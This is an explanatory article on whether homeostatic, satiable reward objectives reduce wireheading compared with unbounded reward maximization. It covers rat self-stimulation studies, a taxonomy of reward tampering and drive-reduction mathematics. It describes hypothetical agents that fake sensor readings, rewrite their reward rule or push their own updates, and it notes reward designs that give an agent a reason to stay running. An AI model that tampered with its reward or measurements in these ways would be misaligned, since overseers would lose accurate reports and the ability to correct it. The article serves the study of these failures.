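# Do bounded homeostatic objectives reduce wireheading incentives compared with unbounded reward maximization?

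## What wireheading is and what the question asks

Wireheading, also called reward tampering, occurs when an agent obtains reward by interfering with the process that measures or computes it, instead of doing what its designers meant the reward to encourage. It is a topic in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns what to do from a numerical score, though the idea goes back to experiments on rats in the 1950s.

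Some researchers propose giving artificial agents homeostatic rewards, which work like hunger or the need for warmth: the agent gains by bringing some quantity back to an ideal level, and has nothing further to gain once it is there. They expect such agents to behave less extremely than agents whose reward can always grow. Because the reward depends on sensed balance, an agent may also gain by tampering with what it senses, which is a form of wireheading. This possibility counts against the common assumption, described in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), that gaming a signal should not be worthwhile if the signal can give only a fixed amount of reward.

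### A robot and its battery

A hypothetical household robot does chores and runs on a battery. A sensor estimates the battery's charge as a number from 0 to 100. Every minute, a program reads that number and issues a reward, which is higher the closer the number is to 100. The designers chose this reward because a robot with a flat battery can't do chores. When the number falls, the robot can raise it by recharging the battery or by altering the sensor, say by bridging two contacts, so that the number stays at 100 whatever the actual charge.

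In reinforcement learning, the robot is an agent, a system that chooses actions. Its policy is the rule that links situations to actions, and "below 30, go to the charger" is part of such a rule. The reward is the number the agent receives at each step. The definition doesn't require the agent to feel anything when it receives a reward.

What counts in choosing a policy is the total reward over time, and most systems weight that total so that sooner counts for more than later. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the total is

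r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Researchers call this sum the return. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that arrives an hour (sixty steps) from now counts for about 55 per cent of the same reward now. With 0.9 it counts for about a fifth of one per cent. The discount factor therefore settles how much a flat battery tonight weighs against a high reading this minute. The best policy, by the agent's own objective, is the one with the highest expected return.

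The robot receives a reward that follows the sensor reading, but the designers intended one that follows the charge in the cells. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) call these the observed and the intended reward, and point out that the agent sees only the observed one. As long as the sensor works, the two rise and fall together and the distinction doesn't matter. Bridging the contacts sends the observed reward to its maximum while the charge keeps dropping.

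### Where the idea comes from

In the early 1950s, James Olds, a psychologist with almost no training in brain surgery, tried to put an electrode into the midbrain of a rat at McGill University. According to *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015), the electrode ended up well forward of its target. Olds then noticed that the rat kept returning to the spot on the table where it had been when he switched on the current. He and Peter Milner, the graduate student who was teaching him the technique, next used a box in which rats could press a bar to stimulate their own brains. They published the results as *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954).

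One early test had almost the same structure as the robot's choice. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) reprints Olds's account. The experimenters withheld food from a rat for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped runway with mash at the end of both arms. Halfway down the right arm, they gave it the current. The rat learned to go to that point and always stopped there, never reaching the food.

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports that rats pressed a pedal to stimulate their own brains up to 7,000 times an hour when the electrodes were at the most effective sites. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. To reach the pedal, well-fed rats crossed a grid that gave their feet far more painful shocks than hungry rats would endure for food. The review *Dopamine and Beyond* also describes rats choosing this stimulation over food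 and water. The term "wireheading" comes from later stories by the science-fiction writer Larry Niven about people who run current into their own brains and neglect everything else.

Even direct stimulation of the brain has a natural stopping point at some electrode sites. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing the lever for as long as they physically could, but rats with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed down. Olds describes one that pressed 1,000 times a day when it had access for one hour, and still only 1,000 times when it had access for all 24, which he called genuine satiation.

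Olds also took his results as strong evidence against the classical theory that reward is only the reduction of a drive such as hunger, since the current added excitation to the brain and the rats worked to get more. Engineers who give artificial agents homeostatic rewards make that theory true of those agents by defining reward as the reduction of a drive. The rats are thus a good illustration of a bypassed reward, but a doubtful guide to agents whose reward is defined differently. The analogy is also limited because experimenters implanted the electrodes and wired up the pedal, so the rats only had to press it, while the robot would have to find the panel.

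### Faking the reading and changing the rule

An agent can tamper with its reward function, which is typically a computer program that turns information about the world into a number, or with the mechanism that collects that information and feeds it to the function. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) drew this distinction in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, and later work mostly follows their classification.

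Faking the reading means tampering with the information the program receives while leaving the program itself unchanged. Everitt and colleagues call this RF-input tampering, where RF stands for reward function. The robot that bridges the contacts behind its panel does this. Its program still rewards a reading near 100, as its designers wrote it to, but the reading is false. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

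Reward-function tampering means changing the program that computes the reward, or changing its output. The robot might rewrite the program so that a reading of 20 gives the reward that a reading of 100 used to give. The sensor would still be accurate, but the robot would get full reward with a nearly flat battery. Moving a homeostatic agent's set-point (the value that counts as ideal) is also reward-function tampering. Everitt and colleagues include interfering with the people or data that update the program. For example, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might design its own update that always gives the maximum reward.

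They built a small grid world to show both kinds. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around, and its designers want diamonds, and no rocks, in a goal area. In one version, two floor tiles store how much a rock and a diamond are worth, and stepping on a tile switches its value between −1 and +1. The agent gets the highest observed reward by setting both values to +1 and then collecting rocks as well as diamonds. In another version, the values stay fixed, but the reward is computed from a view of only the four tiles to the top right of the agent, and certain tiles paste a fake diamond into that view. The agent then gets the highest observed reward by filling the whole view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area. It needs no real diamonds, whereas the first agent still moves real objects around under a corrupted rule.

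The distinction matters because a defence against one kind of wireheading can fail to prevent the other. Suppose the robot judges every plan, including plans to rewrite its reward rule, by its current rule. It then gains nothing by rewriting the rule, because the current rule gives a nearly flat battery a low score. But it can still gain by faking a reading of 100, since the current rule gives that reading the highest score.

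A sensor's reading can change without tampering. A camera image changes when the agent turns its head, and a battery gauge drifts with temperature. Everitt and colleagues therefore count a change as tampering only if it takes the relation between the world and the reading outside the range that the designers intended. Relying on the designers' intentions is a little untidy, but it seems hard to avoid, because disconnecting a sensor can be tampering or maintenance depending on whether the designers want it done.

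Usage of the word "wireheading" varies. Everitt and colleagues use it mostly for tampering with the reward function or its output, and they include the rats because the electrode raised the reward directly. The robot would do the equivalent by writing a high number into the memory where the program stores its result. More recent papers also use the word for faking the readings that the reward function receives. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) applies it to any interference with how rewards are "computed or observed". Metoyer applies it to agents that press a button to reset their own needs, which changes the level of need that the reward function reads but leaves the function as it was. The broad sense is the useful one for homeostatic agents, because their readings are at least as open to tampering as their reward functions.

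### Reward hacking without tampering

Wireheading is one kind of reward hacking, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. The causes it lists fall into two overlapping groups: rewards that do not capture what the designers wanted, and environments with bugs or gaps that let the agent skip the challenge. Much reward hacking involves no tampering. Opryshko and colleagues cite a system that was supposed to stack blocks and was rewarded according to the height of a block's bottom face. It learned to flip the block over. The height was measured accurately and the reward rule was unaltered, but the rule was badly designed.

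The household robot could do something similar if its designers rewarded it for each point of charge gained instead of for its level of charge. It could repeatedly drive in circles to run the battery down and then recharge it. Metoyer calls this farming and distinguishes it from wireheading. In his experiments, the agents that farmed dropped a key and picked it up again because each pick-up relieved a need.

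The line between wireheading and ordinary reward hacking is not always clear. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which treats reward hacking as a generalization of wireheading, describes a hypothetical office-cleaning robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess. If the robot switches off its own vision, it is clearly faking the reading, but if it covers the mess with something opaque, the classification is debatable. Africa and Ting list as ordinary reward hacking a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that the object looked grasped. Everitt and colleagues, however, count holding a picture in front of the camera as tampering, and the gripper's trick is similar.

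Africa and Ting argue that wireheading is still worth distinguishing from ordinary reward hacking because the two need different remedies. The remedy for ordinary reward hacking is to specify more accurately what the designers want. This is not enough to prevent wireheading, because an agent that controls a rule's inputs can get around the rule however well it is written. The agent must instead be unable to control its own reward signal.

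### Three questions in one

The question of whether homeostatic rewards reduce the incentive to wirehead has at least three meanings, and discussions often shift between them.

One of them is the yes-or-no question of whether an ideal planner has any motive to tamper. An ideal planner knows exactly how the house, the charger and the sensor work and computes its best policy without error. It has a motive to tamper if tampering would achieve more than honest behaviour by its own objective. Everitt and colleagues express the underlying idea causally, saying that an agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can do so and doing so increases its observed reward.

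If the answer is yes, the next question is how strong the motive is. The natural measure is the tampering gain, which is the return the agent expects from tampering minus the return it expects from its best honest policy. Suppose the robot expects a return of 90 from using the charger and 92 from bridging the contacts. The gain is 2, so a locked panel that reduced the return from tampering by 3 would remove the motive. If the robot expected 900 from bridging the contacts, the same lock would not deter it. A gain is hard to interpret without something to compare it with, because multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the gain by ten without changing any decision.

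What a real learning system ends up doing also depends on which options it discovers. It tries actions, and training strengthens some of them, so whether it ever finds an opportunity to tamper depends on how it explores. Opryshko and colleagues report that undirected exploration quickly finds the exploits in their small grid worlds, but that random movement is unlikely to trigger them in their simulated-robot tasks.

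A system trained on reward may not aim at reward, as Alex Turner argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. On his account, reward during training reinforces whatever computations led to it. If someone eats pizza while thinking about pizza, the reward strengthens a habit of seeking pizza. If they are thinking that eating pizza will activate their reward circuitry, the reward reinforces that thought instead, which Turner describes as a path to wireheading. So whether a trained agent comes to pursue its reward signal depends on what it was computing when the reward arrived.

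Metoyer's experiments show clearly that the answers can differ. He trained agents with artificial needs on small tasks, such as fetching a key and opening a door to reach a goal, and gave some of them the reset button. His calculations show that the best policy uses the button once or twice per attempt and still completes the task. So the motive exists, but it is slight. In a simplified version of one task, the button adds less than 0.05 to the return, whereas reaching the goal in the full task gives up to 1. Yet most of the trained agents that had the button never learned to complete the task, which no one would have expected from either the existence or the size of the motive.

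A system can also have an incentive to wirehead without acting on it. Everitt and colleagues note that an instrumental goal matters mainly for systems capable enough to act on it. A household robot may have a great deal to gain from two contacts behind a panel, yet keep driving to its charger for years because nothing in its training led it to open the panel.

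## Homeostatic, satiable and bounded objectives defined

Homeostasis is how a living body keeps quantities such as its temperature and blood sugar within a narrow range. In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull based his drive-reduction theory of motivation on it, a theory Olds thought his results with rats contradicted. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) turned drive reduction into a formula for reward that any reinforcement learning algorithm can use, and researchers who build artificial agents with needs have largely adopted its definitions.

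### From set-points to reward

A body or a machine has some number of regulated quantities. Their values at time t form a list, Hₜ, and their ideal values, the set-points, form another list, H*. The drive D is the distance between the two:

D(H) = ( |h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + … )^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the current value of one quantity, h₁* is its set-point, and the modeller chooses the numbers n and m. The vertical bars drop the sign, so five degrees too hot counts the same as five degrees too cold. The drive is zero when every quantity is at its set-point and positive otherwise.

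An action, or simply the passage of time, moves the agent from Hₜ to Hₜ₊₁. Its reward is the drive before the change minus the drive after it:

rₜ = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

The agent gains reward by moving towards its set-points and loses reward by moving away. If nothing changes, the reward is zero, whether the agent is perfectly satisfied or badly deprived. Some later work, such as *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), multiplies this reward by a constant, which changes only the units. An animal can't measure the effect of a meal until it has digested the food, so Keramati and Gutkin assume that it estimates the effect from taste.

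Suppose the household robot regulates its battery charge, with a set-point of 100, and its motor temperature, with a set-point of 40 °C. The charge is 60 and the motor is at 70 °C, so the deviations are 40 and 30. With n and m both equal to 2, the formula gives the straight-line (Euclidean) distance, so the drive is √(40² + 30²) = 50. The robot then swaps its battery for a full one while the motor stays at 70 °C. The deviations are now 0 and 30, so the drive falls to 30 and the reward is 50 − 30 = 20.

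Keramati and Gutkin's text gives m = n = 1 as the Euclidean case, but this is true only for a single regulated quantity. With two quantities, exponents of 1 add up the deviations, so the robot's drive would fall from 70 to 30 and the battery swap would earn 40 instead of 20. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) gives the right values. The error doesn't affect the theory's main results, which hold for any drive that is never negative.

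The exponents do affect how needs trade off. Keramati and Gutkin favour n > m > 1, which makes a meal more rewarding to a hungrier animal and less rewarding to one with another pressing need. Engineers often use the sum of squared deviations instead (n = 2, m = 1), as does Metoyer. Squaring keeps the effect of hunger, but one need no longer reduces the reward for meeting another. In the example, the battery swap would earn a reward of 40² = 1,600 however hot the motor was.

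This objective is satiable because overshooting a set-point lowers the reward. Suppose the battery is full and the motor is at 45 °C, 5 degrees above its set-point. Cooling the motor by 5 degrees gives a reward of 5. Cooling it by 10 degrees gives no reward, because the motor ends up as far below its set-point as it was above it, and cooling it by 15 degrees gives a reward of −5.

It seems wrong to penalize a surplus of some quantities. For example, a robot with more spare parts than it needs has no reason to throw some away. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes a one-sided drive that counts only deficits, on the grounds that a sated agent would not actively make itself hungry again. One-sided and two-sided drives are both satiable, but a surplus brings no benefit under a one-sided drive and does harm under a two-sided one.

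### What the rewards add up to

If D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on are the drive at successive moments, the robot's return is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

D₁ occurs here twice, once as −D₁ and once as +γD₁, and the two leave −(1 − γ)D₁. In the same way D₂ leaves −(1 − γ)γD₂. Collecting all the terms gives

return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

This sum telescopes, which means that neighbouring terms cancel. The result is the starting drive, minus a small penalty for every later moment when the drive is above zero.

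Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that finish at the set-point. Metoyer's version also covers an agent that stops somewhere else after k steps. In that case the last drive counts in full, as −γᵏ⁻¹Dₖ, rather than being weighted by 1 − γ. The agent would have lost the same amount by staying at that level of drive forever, so stopping early with an unmet need does not avoid that loss.

The table gives three routes from a drive of 50 to a drive of zero.

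| Drive at each moment | Rewards | Return, γ = 0.9 | Return, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 10, 0 | 20, 20, 10 | 46.1 | 50 |
| 50, 40, 20, 0 | 10, 20, 20 | 44.2 | 50 |
| 50, 90, 10, 0 | −40, 80, 10 | 40.1 | 50 |

No policy can earn a return greater than the starting drive, D₀, because the drive is never negative and every term after D₀ in the formula can only lower the return. This holds however long the agent runs and whatever the discount factor. Metoyer's agents start each attempt with three needs at 0.5, so their starting drive is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and he uses this limit to work out what an agent could gain from a reset button. The limit applies whether the agent presses the button or actually meets its needs, because the proof makes no assumption about how the drive came down.

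The ceiling on reward depends on penalizing the agent as its needs grow. In Metoyer's reward, needs rise a little at every step, and each rise counts as a small negative reward that cancels part of the later relief. If a designer rewarded the relief but ignored the growth, there would be no ceiling, and the robot could collect unlimited reward by repeatedly draining and recharging its battery.

A fixed bonus causes the same problem. For comparison, Metoyer gave some agents a constant reward for each event, such as picking up a key, with no limit on how often they could collect it. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin themselves add a constant to the reward for very tasty food. Their simulated animal settles above its set-point, and because each portion brings the constant again, the undiscounted total reward has no upper limit.

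**Reward and stability.** The starting drive is fixed before the agent acts, so if γ is less than 1, the agent can raise its return only by lowering the discounted sum of its later drives. The policy that earns the most reward is therefore also the one that keeps the agent closest to its set-points over time. This equivalence is Keramati and Gutkin's central theorem. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) proves the same result for an agent whose state changes continuously, using integration by parts instead of the telescoping sum.

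The theorem concerns the whole future, so the best policy may increase the drive now to prevent a larger deviation later. Keramati and Gutkin illustrate this with an experiment on alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The experimenters gave animals a distinctive signal before each daily injection, and over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day they gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. The animals had learned to warm themselves in advance. Unlike a thermostat, which responds only after the temperature falls, a simulated agent with drive-reduction reward also learned to do this, because warming up early loses it less reward than the cold would.

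**No discounting.** When γ is 1, the factor 1 − γ is zero and the return is the starting drive minus the final drive. The route makes no difference, as the last column of the table shows. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to walking over a hill. If each metre down adds as much reward as a metre up takes away, the total depends only on where the walk begins and ends. An agent that came close to death on the way to its set-point would score as well as one that went straight there. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that homeostatic agents must discount the future to stay stable.

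As a result, an agent that discounts only slightly has little incentive to reduce a drive quickly. Suppose the robot has a drive of 50 and can remove it all in one step, either now or in an hour. Acting now earns 50. Waiting an hour earns about 27 with a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, but 49.7 with a factor of 0.9999. A very patient robot therefore loses little reward by spending an hour with a flat battery, even though patience normally makes an agent care more about its long-run condition.

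### The comparison with reward shaping

Engineers had already encountered telescoping rewards in reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to a task so that an agent learns it faster. Shaping can go badly wrong. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle rider, rewarding it for riding towards a goal but not punishing it for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

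In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed how a designer can add extra rewards without changing which policy is best for the task. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. They also proved that no other kind of extra reward for transitions is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

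The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give an example without discounting. An agent moves along a row of positions towards a goal that gives a reward of 100, and each move gives a reward of −1. If every move to the right earns an extra 3, moving right and then back gives 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent gets more reward by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If the designer instead gives each position a potential 3 higher than the position to its left, the move back also loses an extra 3, and the two moves give 2 − 4 = −2.

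The proof is the same kind of cancellation. In a task that never ends, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, whatever the agent does, so they cannot favour one policy over another. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the potential has to stay within fixed limits if the task is endless, and is usually set to zero in every final state if the task ends. He also corrects a common overstatement by pointing out that single moves around a loop can still earn positive shaping reward, though the agent can't improve its total by looping.

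Homeostatic reward looks almost identical. Take the potential to be minus the drive, so that satisfied states have the highest potential. For a move that changes the drive from D to D′, the shaping reward is D − γD′, while the homeostatic reward is D − D′. The relation between them is

D − D′ = (D − γD′) − (1 − γ)D′

The first bracket is pure shaping and does not affect which policy is best. The homeostatic reward therefore influences the best policy only through −(1 − γ)D′, a small penalty for the drive that remains after each move. A homeostatic agent prefers stability only because its reward does not multiply D′ by γ.

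It also means that a designer who adds homeostatic reward to a task can't assume the best way of doing it will stay the same. On 199 of 200 layouts of Metoyer's key-and-door task with his fastest-growing needs, the best route he found included dropping the key and picking it up again, which does nothing for the task. Part of the reason is that his episodes end with some needs unmet, and the last drive counts in full. Shaping with a potential of zero at the end would have kept the shortest route the best.

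### Four kinds of bounded objective

Drive reduction is one of several objectives that people call bounded. Three others are a penalty for each moment of deviation, a reward with a maximum at each step, and a threshold beyond which more reward doesn't count. They are easy to confuse because they all have a limit somewhere. To compare them, we can assume the robot regulates only its battery, with a drive D equal to 100 minus the charge.

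| Objective | Reward each minute | Most the undiscounted total can reach | Reward for another minute at full charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive reduction | D before − D after | The starting drive | 0 |
| Per-step penalty | −D | 0 | 0 |
| Per-step cap | 100 − D | No limit | 100 |
| Threshold g | Task reward, ignored beyond a total of g | g | 0 once the total is g |

A per-step penalty subtracts the drive from the reward at every minute. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin point out that a control engineer would state the problem this way, with the drive as the quantity to minimize. For an endless run with discounting, the telescoping identity shows that the drive-reduction return equals D₀ plus (1 − γ) times the penalty return. The two objectives therefore have the same best policy if nothing besides the drive affects the reward. But the penalty gives the drive 1/(1 − γ) times as much weight, which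 is 100 times as much when γ is 0.99. If the designers then add the same reward for chores to both objectives, a flat battery counts 100 times as much against the chores under the penalty as under drive reduction.

The penalty and drive reduction also differ when there is no discounting. A robot that sits with a flat battery for a week and then recharges gets the same drive-reduction total as one that recharged at once, but it incurs a penalty of 100 for each minute of that week.

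A reward with a per-step cap has a maximum value for each minute. The robot's original reward, which is highest when the reading is 100, has such a cap. If that reward is 100 − D, it exceeds the penalty by exactly 100 every minute, so the same policy is also best under both over a run of fixed length.

This changes if the robot can affect how long it runs. Suppose its battery is old and never gets above 90. Under the penalty, the robot loses 10 a minute, so shutting down would prevent further losses. Under the capped reward, it gains 90 a minute, so it does best by staying on as long as possible. Under drive reduction, it gets nothing for staying at 90 and loses nothing by shutting down there. A constant that seems trivial can therefore determine whether an agent has a reason to keep itself running.

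The cap applies to the reward for each minute, not to the lifetime total. At 100 a minute, a robot with a full battery collects 144,000 in a day and about 52.6 million in a year, and a second year doubles the total. Discounting limits the total to 100/(1 − γ), or 10,000 when γ is 0.99, but the robot approaches that limit only by collecting the maximum every minute forever. The objective is therefore bounded but not satiable, because another minute with a full battery always adds to the total.

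The standard setting for reinforcement learning theory, which Bahrpeyma also uses, has a bounded reward and a discount factor below 1. Together, these bound the return. Most textbook agents therefore already have bounded objectives in this weak sense, including agents that would always take more reward if they could get it. A claim that bounding an objective changes an agent's behaviour needs a stronger definition of "bounded".

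The remaining kind, a threshold that counts as enough, is closest to the usual meaning of "satisfied". The designers choose a total, g, and the agent tries only to avoid falling short of it. If g is 500 points of housework, a policy that reliably earns 500 is as good as one that reliably earns 5,000. *Optimizing Return Distributions* relates this to satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's idea of looking for a good enough option instead of the best one.

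An agent with a threshold has to track how much it has collected, because an action that is valuable before the threshold can be worthless after it. *Optimizing Return Distributions* adds a running balance to the agent's observations. An agent that gets one point per apple, starts with a balance of −3 and tries to get as close to zero as possible will collect exactly three apples. If it is penalized only for a shortfall, it will collect at least three and be indifferent to any more. Designers can change the target by changing the starting balance, without training a new agent.

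The same paper connects these goals to homeostasis. If the balance represents an agent's distance from its set-point, the general method for turning such a goal into ordinary rewards yields Keramati and Gutkin's drive-reduction reward. Without discounting, these rewards telescope to D₀ minus the agent's final drive, so the agent maximizes their sum by ending up as close to its set-point as it can.

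### Needs that return

An agent with a satiable objective can stop working once its needs are met, but it has to start again when they return, as they do when batteries run down or bodies use up food. Suppose the household robot loses 40 points of charge every day and recharges every evening. Under drive reduction, it loses 40 points of reward each day as the battery drains and regains them when it recharges. Over a year it loses and regains 14,600 points of reward, so its undiscounted total is zero. It still has to keep recharging, because otherwise the drive would climb to 100 and stay there.

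Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, built an agent that works this way. It is a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints that walks around a walled area looking for red and blue food. Each colour supplies a different nutrient. In the simplest version, both nutrient levels fall by 0.00015 at every step, and eating one item of food raises the matching level by 0.1. The set-point for each nutrient is zero, and the robot dies if either level goes below −1 or above 1. Otherwise, the episode ends after 60,000 steps, which represent 50 minutes.

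To keep its nutrients level for that long, the robot has to eat about 90 items of each colour, but it can earn little reward for doing so. The homeostatic reward is 100 times the fall in the squared distance from the set-point, and each nutrient starts between −1/6 and 1/6. The robot can therefore earn at most 100 × (1/36 + 1/36), or about 5.6, over the whole episode, minus small costs for effort and bad posture. A robot that starts exactly at its set-point can't earn a total above zero. But if it stops eating, both nutrients reach −1 after about 6,700 steps, and it loses 200.

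## The argument that satiable drives make agents less extreme

The simulated robot that forages for red and blue food has to keep eating, but it never has a reason to eat more than it needs. Several researchers hope that more capable systems with similar drives would also avoid extreme behavior. They contrast such systems with the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because its goal has no upper limit.

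The fullest statement of the case is *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (Pihlakas and Three Laws, 2025). Roland Pihlakas is an independent researcher, and his co-author writes under the name Three Laws. Their reward is minus a weighted sum of squared deviations from several set-points, which is the per-step penalty with one term for each need. Their argument comes down to four premises:

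1. The agent can gain only a limited amount, because each need has an ideal level.
2. Effort gains less and less as a quantity nears its set-point, and going past the set-point loses reward.
3. The agent has to meet several needs together, so it can't afford to push any one of them to an extreme.
4. An agent that has met its needs rests.

They conclude that such an agent has less incentive to act in extreme and possibly destructive ways.

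### How much there is to gain

By simple arithmetic, the return from reducing a drive can't exceed the drive's starting level, but the effect of this bound on behaviour is less certain. Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, argues that bounded objectives lower the stakes of optimization and so weaken the incentive for extreme actions. *Hedonic loops taming RL* (Millidge, 2023) applies the same idea to power. Money, computing capacity and influence help with almost any goal, so an agent with unbounded reward always has a use for more of them. Millidge expects this motive to be much weaker if the goal is bounded and fairly easy to achieve. He adds that satiable goals are likely to be safest when a broad range of outcomes counts as good enough.

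The argument depends heavily on the goal being easy. A heater can keep one room at 20 °C. An agent tasked with keeping a whole city's outdoor air at 20 °C has the same maximum reward, but it could use every power station in the country. If the designers choose a set-point that the agent can never reach, the agent always has a reason to gather more resources.

A ceiling on gains does not limit losses. Under a squared penalty, the household robot loses 100 points a minute if its motor is 10 degrees too hot, and 10,000 if it is 100 degrees too hot. Pihlakas and Three Laws recommend penalizing large deviations this heavily, so that an agent under pressure can accept small violations of a safety objective but almost never large ones. The stakes are therefore low only near the set-points. Someone who could threaten to overheat the motor would have strong leverage over the robot, even though nobody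 could tempt it with an unlimited reward.

### Enough and too much

The squared penalty makes effort less rewarding as the robot approaches a set-point. With a set-point of 40 °C, cooling the motor from 70 °C to 60 °C reduces the penalty by 500, from 900 to 400. Cooling it from 50 °C to 40 °C reduces the penalty by only 100. If the penalty were the plain distance from the set-point, each degree of cooling would reduce it by the same amount until the motor reached 40 °C.

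The penalty for excess distinguishes this proposal from "mild optimization", a family of proposals for agents that do not try as hard as they can. A homeostatic agent actively avoids getting more than it needs, whereas a mild optimizer just doesn't try to get more.

Satiable drives are supposed to help with Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once people or machines optimize it. Food intake is a good guide to an animal's health when food is scarce. An animal that got a fixed reward for every mouthful would keep eating through any surplus until it harmed itself. Hunger prevents this because it fades as the animal eats, making food less rewarding, so the animal turns to something else before eating more would harm its health. Millidge hopes that similar feedback loops could control the side effects of strong optimization in artificial agents.

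A homeostatic loop works only if the designers put the set-point in the range where the measure is still a good guide to what they want. Human appetite shows how this can go wrong. Almost nobody drinks a harmful amount of water, but many people overeat now that rich, tasty food is always available, because appetite evolved when it was not.

Giving an agent a satiable objective also doesn't guarantee that training will make it moderate. Pihlakas built small grid worlds to test this. The agent moves around a five-by-five grid, and in the homeostatic tasks it senses its own hunger or thirst and loses points for having too little or too much. He trained agents with three standard learning algorithms, each in three configurations, for about a million steps per trial. He compared them with an agent that moved at random and one that followed hand-written rules. The average scores below are for grids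 whose layout changed between episodes.

| Task | Random moves | Best trained agent | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, with no limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.90 |
| Food, with a set range | −90.75 | −90.68 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink, each with a set range | −181.76 | −182.10 | 16.12 |

The best agent learned to collect unlimited food almost perfectly, but no agent did meaningfully better than chance when it had to eat the right amount. Keeping the layout fixed raised the best score on the single-need task only to −72.91. The agents lost points for undereating as well as overeating, so these totals don't show that they behaved like maximizers. The results do suggest that an agent can fail to learn moderation even when moderation is rewarded, although other algorithms can learn it, as the foraging robot's did.

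### Several needs at once

Eating twice as much does not make up for having nothing to drink, and the squared penalty reflects this. Suppose the household robot is 40 points short of charge, its motor is 40 degrees too hot, and it has time to remove 40 units of deviation in total. If it spends all its time on one need, the other still leaves a penalty of 40² = 1,600. If it divides its time equally, the total penalty is 20² + 20² = 800. If the penalty were the plain sum of the deviations, both plans would leave a penalty of 40, so the robot would have no reason to balance its needs and would work on whichever was easier to fix.

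But balance protects only what the designers included in the objectives. A robot that keeps its charge and motor temperature in perfect balance may still break vases. Pihlakas and Three Laws would therefore add objectives such as causing few side effects and not harming people, each of which needs its own measure and set-point.

Having several needs also may not make an agent different in kind. In the discussion of *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011), one participant pointed out that several requirements can always be combined into one. If an agent needs at least 5 units of food and 3 of water, it can subtract 5 from its food and 3 from its water and keep the smaller result from being negative. Another participant replied that a longer list of needs still makes neglect harder, because anything missing from the list is more likely to be connected with something on it.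 This seems plausible for an agent that has to keep a family healthy, solvent and content, but not for one that only looks after a battery and a motor.

Most useful agents also have open-ended goals, such as earning money, where more is always better. Pihlakas has a research agenda for training agents on both kinds of goal. Pihlakas and Three Laws summarize it as "moderation" and "balancing". Moderation applies to needs with an ideal level. Balancing applies mainly to open-ended goals, which should have diminishing returns so that the agent prefers average results on all of them to extreme results on a few. Both use concave functions, in which each further unit adds less benefit or does more harm than the one before.

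The logarithm is a common choice for open-ended goals. Under a logarithmic reward, going from 100 dollars to 200 adds about 0.69 points, the same as going from 1 million to 2 million. A homeostatic need will usually outweigh such a goal. If both have the same weight, a deviation of 5 units loses the agent 25 points, and it would have to multiply its money by about 72 billion to make up for it. However, a logarithm has no ceiling, so an agent with even one goal of this kind can always gain by doing more, and neither the first premise nor the fourth applies to it.

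### A satisfied agent at rest

Pihlakas and Three Laws describe an AI tasked with making 100 paperclips. Once it has about that many and its other needs are within their target range, it can stay idle. They argue that this limits the damage it might do. It also makes the agent easier to correct, because an idle agent has no strong reason to stop people from giving it new targets.

The main objection is that an agent can never be certain that it has succeeded. Suppose it gets 1 point if there are exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and nothing otherwise, and it is 99.99 per cent sure that there are 100. A recount that made it 99.9999 per cent sure would raise its expected reward from 0.9999 to 0.999999, a tiny gain but more than it would get by resting. The same applies to a second recount, a camera above the bin and a wall around it. Armstrong had already remarked that an agent with a bounded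 objective might "obsessively count" the paperclips it has. Pihlakas and Three Laws similarly concede that an AI with too strong a safety objective might spend the whole universe's resources on verifying that it is safe, so they would give safety checks diminishing returns too.

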